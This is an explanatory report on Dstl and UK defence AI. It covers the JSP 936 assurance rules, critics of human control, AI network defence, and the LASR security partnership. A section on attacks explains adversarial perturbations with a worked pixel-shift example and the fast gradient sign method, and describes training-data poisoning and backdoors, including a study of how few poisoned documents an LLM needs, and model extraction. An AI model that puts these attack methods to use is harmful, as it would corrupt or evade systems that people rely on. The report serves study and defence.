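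The Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued binding rules two years later in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. They cover everything from human resources software to weapons. The directive does not name Dstl, but it applies to MOD staff who provide research at any stage of maturity, so it covers Dstl's scientists. The Defence AI Centre, to which Dstl contributes staff, helps manage the directive.

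JSP 936 turns much of the biscuit book's advice into obligations. A team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including those from bad data. It must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team must use the verification data. It must show that the system behaves acceptably across its "operational design domain", the conditions developers designed it for, and safely outside it. After an update, it must test old behaviours as well as new ones, in case the update has undone any of the old ones. Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings, and withdraw it if it behaves unacceptably.

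The directive also says that it may be impossible to explain how a learned system reached a particular decision, and relies on testing instead to establish the overall risk. Meers wanted commanders to be able to understand the advice they received, which is a more demanding standard.

Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk. The organisation concerned handles minor risks, while the most serious go to the MOD's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that remains when all safeguards work as intended, so a team that overrates its safeguards could keep a dangerous project from the people who should see it.

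How far the MOD complies with the directive is harder to establish. The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The UK Defence Journal reported that each major organisation in the MOD has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. The Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioners' handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as a guide to the evidence the MOD will expect from suppliers. But Cockburn and Farrow (2026) reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* and still found practical challenges in carrying them out. The second part of *JSP 936*, with the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available.

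### Human control and the critics

The MOD says people must keep "meaningful human control" over AI systems through "context-appropriate human involvement". Humans remain responsible for what a system does, and teams must show that there is no gap in accountability. Control might also mean limiting in advance where, when and against what a system may act, so the policy does not promise that a person will approve every strike. The ministry accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team can find an acceptable design.

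Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that records the harm weapons do to civilians, has published two articles criticising the UK's approach to military AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in question while the country speeds up its adoption of AI. Overton (2026) adds in *Autonomous military targeting* that the MOD fails to record civilian harm. If so, this is a serious gap in assurance as well as ethics, because nobody can monitor a targeting system in service without counting its worst errors. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) similarly called for tighter limits in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

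The charge of secrecy is the easiest to support. Outsiders have no performance figures from the three trials and cannot read the risk toolkit. The MOD has also refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force programmes involving AI, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The MOD has good reason to hide how often a missile-warning system fails, because an enemy could use that information, but it has much less reason to withhold the toolkit, which is a blank form for assessing ethical risk.

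Dependence on contractors is less clearly a fault. Roke and CGI built the software for Formidable Shield, and Dstl could hardly have done the whole industry's work itself. But the MOD needs to see enough of a supplier's data and methods to judge the product. Under JSP 936, teams must demand evidence of competence from suppliers, and the MOD may have to do extra assurance work itself where that evidence falls short.

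On safeguards, the MOD points to its rules, which are demanding on paper, while critics point to what happens when armed forces are in a hurry. Drone Wars UK draws on a Bloomberg investigation of the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people in February 2026. People approved the targets, but officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too much on the AI in their targeting system and some expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its own findings more than six months later, so it remains uncertain how far this caused the strike. It is still a clear example of the danger Stilgoe had described, that people can misjudge a system's limits while formally in control.

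Britain is developing its own AI-supported targeting network, the Digital Targeting Web. The MOD has also replaced its AI ethics advisory panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group" and given Taskforce RAID £100 million and exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The critics have a strong case if these exemptions cover JSP 936, which is unclear from the wording.

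## How does Dstl study attacks on AI, and what is its part in LASR?

In its advice on assurance, Dstl tells testers to plan for an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Dstl lists "AI vulnerabilities" among the areas its staff and partners work on, but it has published little about them. It has been far more open about using AI to defend computer networks, which is a different subject. Dstl is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), but its role there is unclear.

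### Altered inputs, poisoned data and stolen models

The most familiar attack changes the input to a system already in use. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on a vehicle so that a camera system misidentifies it, or change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The first targets were spam filters. Interest grew after researchers showed in 2013 that image-recognition neural networks were also vulnerable, as Walter, Barrett and Tam recount in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025).

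Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful examples in the system's training data. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Walter and colleagues imagine a mark on a buoy that makes a vessel's camera system report an oil tanker.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many bad documents an attacker must add to a large language model's training text for an attack to work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of very different sizes on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and found that the attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents each time. One of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis, co-leads a centre at the Alan Turing Institute that Dstl helped to set up, but that is not enough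 to credit the result to Dstl.

In extraction, an attacker queries a system many times and uses the answers to copy the model or work out what was in its training data. Armed forces have reason to worry about both. Their training images may be secret because they show what a sensor can see, and an enemy with a copy of the model can practise altering inputs without being noticed.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security, has published a framework for describing attacks on AI. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the NCSC thinks machine learning gives attackers more targets than traditional software does, partly because developers work quickly and reuse open-source components.

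### How 10,000 small changes add up

A toy example shows why changes too small to see can fool a machine. Suppose a classifier decides whether a picture contains a vehicle. The picture has 10,000 pixels, and each has a brightness x between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

If the score is above zero, the answer is "vehicle". The weights are positive for some pixels and negative for others, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.01.

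An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of the pixel's weight, an average of 0.0001. Ten thousand such changes lower it by 1, so a picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier no longer finds a vehicle. Each pixel has moved by only two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

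Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A system can therefore cope well with grainy images and still fail under attack, so ordinary tests with noisy pictures would not reveal the problem. The attack also has less effect when there are fewer inputs. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, it would move the score by only 0.01.

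Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often respond almost linearly to small changes in their inputs. The fast gradient sign method, published in 2014, calculates how the network's output responds to each input and uses those responses the way the toy attacker used the weights. This requires access to the inside of the model. Without that access, an attacker can try many alterations and keep those that work best.

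### Checking one sensor against another

Walter and colleagues tested a defence with data from an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates. They compared the boat's camera data with its radar data and with AIS, the radio signals in which ships report their identity and position. If the camera model detects a ship where the radar shows nothing, their system lowers its confidence that the ship is real.

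They measured error as the average squared gap between the system's confidence and the truth. Against printed-style patches that fooled only the camera model, the comparison cut the error from 0.25 to zero. Retraining the camera model on examples of such patches, a standard defence, cut it only to 0.20. The comparison did less well against alterations that attacked the radar and AIS models together, cutting the error from 0.50 to 0.32, while simply compressing the image cut it to 0.20.

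The researchers also claim a reduction of up to 100% for false radar and AIS signals, which they achieved with one false signal at a time. With three, the error fell only from 0.64 to 0.51, and with five from 0.62 to 0.44, so an enemy who can fake several signals at once remains a problem. SAPIENT, Dstl's standard for connecting sensors, should make such comparisons easier to build into military systems, but Dstl had no known part in the Plymouth research.

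### Robotic vehicles under attack in Australia

Dstl's best-known public test of AI under attack is TORVICE, short for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments. Australia, the UK and the US ran it under AUKUS, their defence partnership. Savage (2024) reported for Janes that the trial took place from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia.

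The UK and the US supplied robotic ground vehicles, including the six-wheeled Viking, which can carry up to 750 kg. Some stood in for autonomous missile launchers, but none carried weapons. Australian scientists attacked the vehicles during missions such as scouting a route. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the scientists used electronic warfare and lasers, and interfered with the signals that vehicles use to determine their position and the time. They also tested whether the vehicles could stay connected to their network.

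The aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. "We need to understand how robust these systems are when subject to attack," Guy Powell, Dstl's technical authority for the trial, said in Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. Dstl reported "a large number of missions", but the official accounts do not show how many missions the vehicles completed, which attacks stopped them or how they performed when not under attack. The Australian department said the three countries had "successfully demonstrated the integration" of AI and autonomy, which suggests the equipment worked together but is not evidence that the vehicles withstood the attacks.

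It is also unclear how much of TORVICE was adversarial machine learning. Jamming satellite navigation can stop a vehicle that contains no AI. Dazzling a camera with a laser alters the input to a vision system, but much more crudely than an attack designed around the model's weights. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) quotes Kimberly Sablon, a US defence official, on "rigorous red teaming", which means attacking one's own systems to find their faults. Sablon could have meant TORVICE or the first AUKUS trial, held near Salisbury in April 2023. The scientists may well have attacked the AI models directly in either trial without publicising it.

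In December 2023, two months after TORVICE ended and before any findings were public, AUKUS defence ministers announced that their countries would bring resilient, autonomous AI into national programmes during 2024.

### Using AI to defend networks

*AI Security*, from the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, distinguishes securing AI systems from using AI to strengthen cyber security. Most of the research that Dstl has publicly funded is on using AI for cyber security. Its largest known project of this kind was Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), which aimed to let military vehicles, ships and other platforms detect a cyber-attack, fight it off and recover without human help.

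ARCD was due to end in March 2025 after four years. By then it had spent more than £20 million on research and awarded over 100 tasks to companies and universities, according to Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). Frazer-Nash managed the development of the defences, and the defence company QinetiQ ran most of the testing. The engineering firm BMT installed a team of learning programs on Dstl's replica of the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery, which was probably a world first. Other suppliers tested a "cyber first aid" program on a Dstl drone.

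A six-month project to automatically find and repair weaknesses in computers went less well. It scanned the computers remotely but ran out of time to complete the repairs, and its scanning software missed several weaknesses that the researchers had planted. By its final year, ARCD was offering some of its tools to human defenders, a more modest use than the "Full Auto" defence it had set out to explore.

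The newsletter also mentions research on backdoors in machine-learned programs that defend networks, by the AI for Cyber Defence centre that Dstl and the Turing set up under ARCD. A program with a backdoor could defend a network well but let an attacker through when it receives a particular pattern. This research is the clearest public case of Dstl funding work on attacks against AI itself, though the newsletter gives no method or results.

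The NCSC and Dstl funded *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, a study by three researchers at the Turing (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026). It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers usually give a program that defends a network detailed rewards, with a penalty for every infected computer and further penalties for costly actions. The researchers compared these with much simpler rewards, such as +1 when no computer is infected, −1 when all are, and 0 otherwise.

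Bates and colleagues first had to correct the scoring. The usual method counts infected computers at the end of each time step, so a defender that lets an attacker in and cleans up within the same step looks perfect. They instead counted the highest number infected at any point in the step. If three computers were infected midway and two at the end, the score was three.

They trained defenders on simulated networks of 2 to 50 computers, and on a more realistic simulation of a company network with 13. They repeated the training 25 times for each set-up and tested the results over 1,000 simulated episodes. On the simpler networks, the +1/−1 reward gave the best protection on average, and training with the detailed rewards was about ten times more erratic. But a reward consisting only of −1 when every computer was infected gave the worst protection. This fits the researchers' conclusion that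 simple rewards work only if the program receives them often.

The finding matters because a defender trained on a badly chosen reward may have weaknesses that nobody notices until an attack. But the simulated attackers followed fixed strategies, and a real attacker would study the defender's habits. The company simulation came from another Dstl-funded project at the Turing. *CybORG++* (Emerson and colleagues, 2024) had fixed bugs in a public training environment and provided a faster version of it.

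Most learned defenders also work only on networks of the size and layout they trained on. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) address this by converting each network into a summary of fixed size and giving the defender a short list of actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". Their employer, Riskaware, was an ARCD supplier, though they do not credit Dstl with funding the study. In a simulation, one of the new defenders, copied to every part of the network, cut the penalty for damage by 69% compared with doing nothing, while a standard set of defenders cut it by 58%. The new defender acted 6–7% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the standard ones.

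Dstl continued this work after ARCD. In September 2025 its staff spoke at a conference in Bristol about autonomous network defence and about "RAGING MINOTAUR", which aims to build better artificial attackers for defenders to train against. The conference programme in Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Applied Machine Learning for Cyber Security* (2025) also includes a talk on protecting language models from poisoned data, but the speaker was from the defence company Raytheon.

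### The launch of LASR

Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced LASR at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference on 25 November 2024. In Plexal's quotation of the speech, he described a new laboratory "at the University of Oxford". The LASR (2024) notice rightly omits those words from the same quotation, because LASR is a partnership between several institutions, including Oxford.

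The government gave LASR an initial £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund and invited industry to add more, calling this arrangement "catalytic". The initial funding is less than half of what Dstl's ARCD spent on research. In *Security Matters* magazine, Sims listed the government partners as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. LASR also planned to work with allies, starting with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

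The four partners outside central government have described their own roles:

- The University of Oxford trains researchers, starting with ten doctoral students across five departments. Its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies the risks in AI supply chains and how ready countries are for them.
- The Alan Turing Institute does research for LASR's national security goals and organises further research at other universities.
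- Queen's University Belfast works with companies to develop and demonstrate AI-based security technology, through its Centre for Secure Information Technologies.
- Plexal, an innovation company in east London, brings in start-ups, large firms and investors, and helps turn research into products.

The Alan Turing Institute also works on attacks that use AI. In June 2026 it advertised for researchers to join its Offensive Security Unit, which is part of LASR and builds prototypes of AI-enabled hacking techniques before criminals or hostile states use them. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance, so much of the unit's work is unlikely to become public.

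### How LASR differs from the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a government team that studies the risks of advanced AI and works directly with the companies that develop the leading models. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. LASR, a partnership that includes the institute, focuses on whether organisations can use AI without an enemy corrupting, stealing or hijacking it. LASR is also supposed to help British companies sell products that prevent such attacks.

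If a bank or a ministry downloads a ready-made model with a hidden backdoor, the problem falls within LASR's remit, even if the model is far too weak to interest the institute. LASR and the institute overlap on hacking with AI, which the Turing's unit studies for LASR and the institute counts among its specialisms.

### What LASR had produced by late 2026

Most of what LASR has made public is programmes and invitations for proposals. In January 2026 it invited proposals on the security of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and of the computers and networks that AI runs on. A third call, on supply chains, was open from March to July, according to LASR's *Advancing knowledge. Driving growth. Securing the future of AI*. The exact dates may be unreliable, because parts of LASR's website still contain placeholder text. LASR does not seem to have said who won or how much they received.

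A collaboration with the network equipment company Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC is the clearest sign that industry took up the government's invitation. Plexal's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* says it will support research and demonstration projects from the North West of England, but gives no sum. Plexal has also run programmes for groups of companies and opened an online community called LASR Connect, which it has since archived.

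LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* covers the same three subjects as the 2026 calls and lists no papers. Researchers at Oxford, Belfast or the Turing may have published LASR-funded work under their own institutions' names. Ten doctoral students who began after the launch would have had little time to publish by the end of 2026.

### What Dstl contributes

Dstl is on the November 2024 list of LASR's partners, but neither organisation appears to have explained what Dstl does there. The initial funding came from the Integrated Security Fund, so Dstl did not have to pay for the launch. It could have added money later, lent staff, supplied military problems for others to solve or opened its test facilities.

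Dstl probably contributes problems and test facilities to LASR, though this is inferred from what it has. It has drones, a replica of a warship's control system, and scientists who know which failures would matter in a war, all of which a university would struggle to obtain. Some accounts of the partnership don't mention Dstl. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*, for example, leaves it off the list of partners. Even if Dstl is formally a partner, that doesn't show that it did the Turing's hacking research or Oxford's work on supply chains.

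Outside LASR, Dstl also works with some of the same institutions. It funded the Turing's research on network defence before LASR existed, and the AI Security Institute names LASR and Dstl as separate partners.
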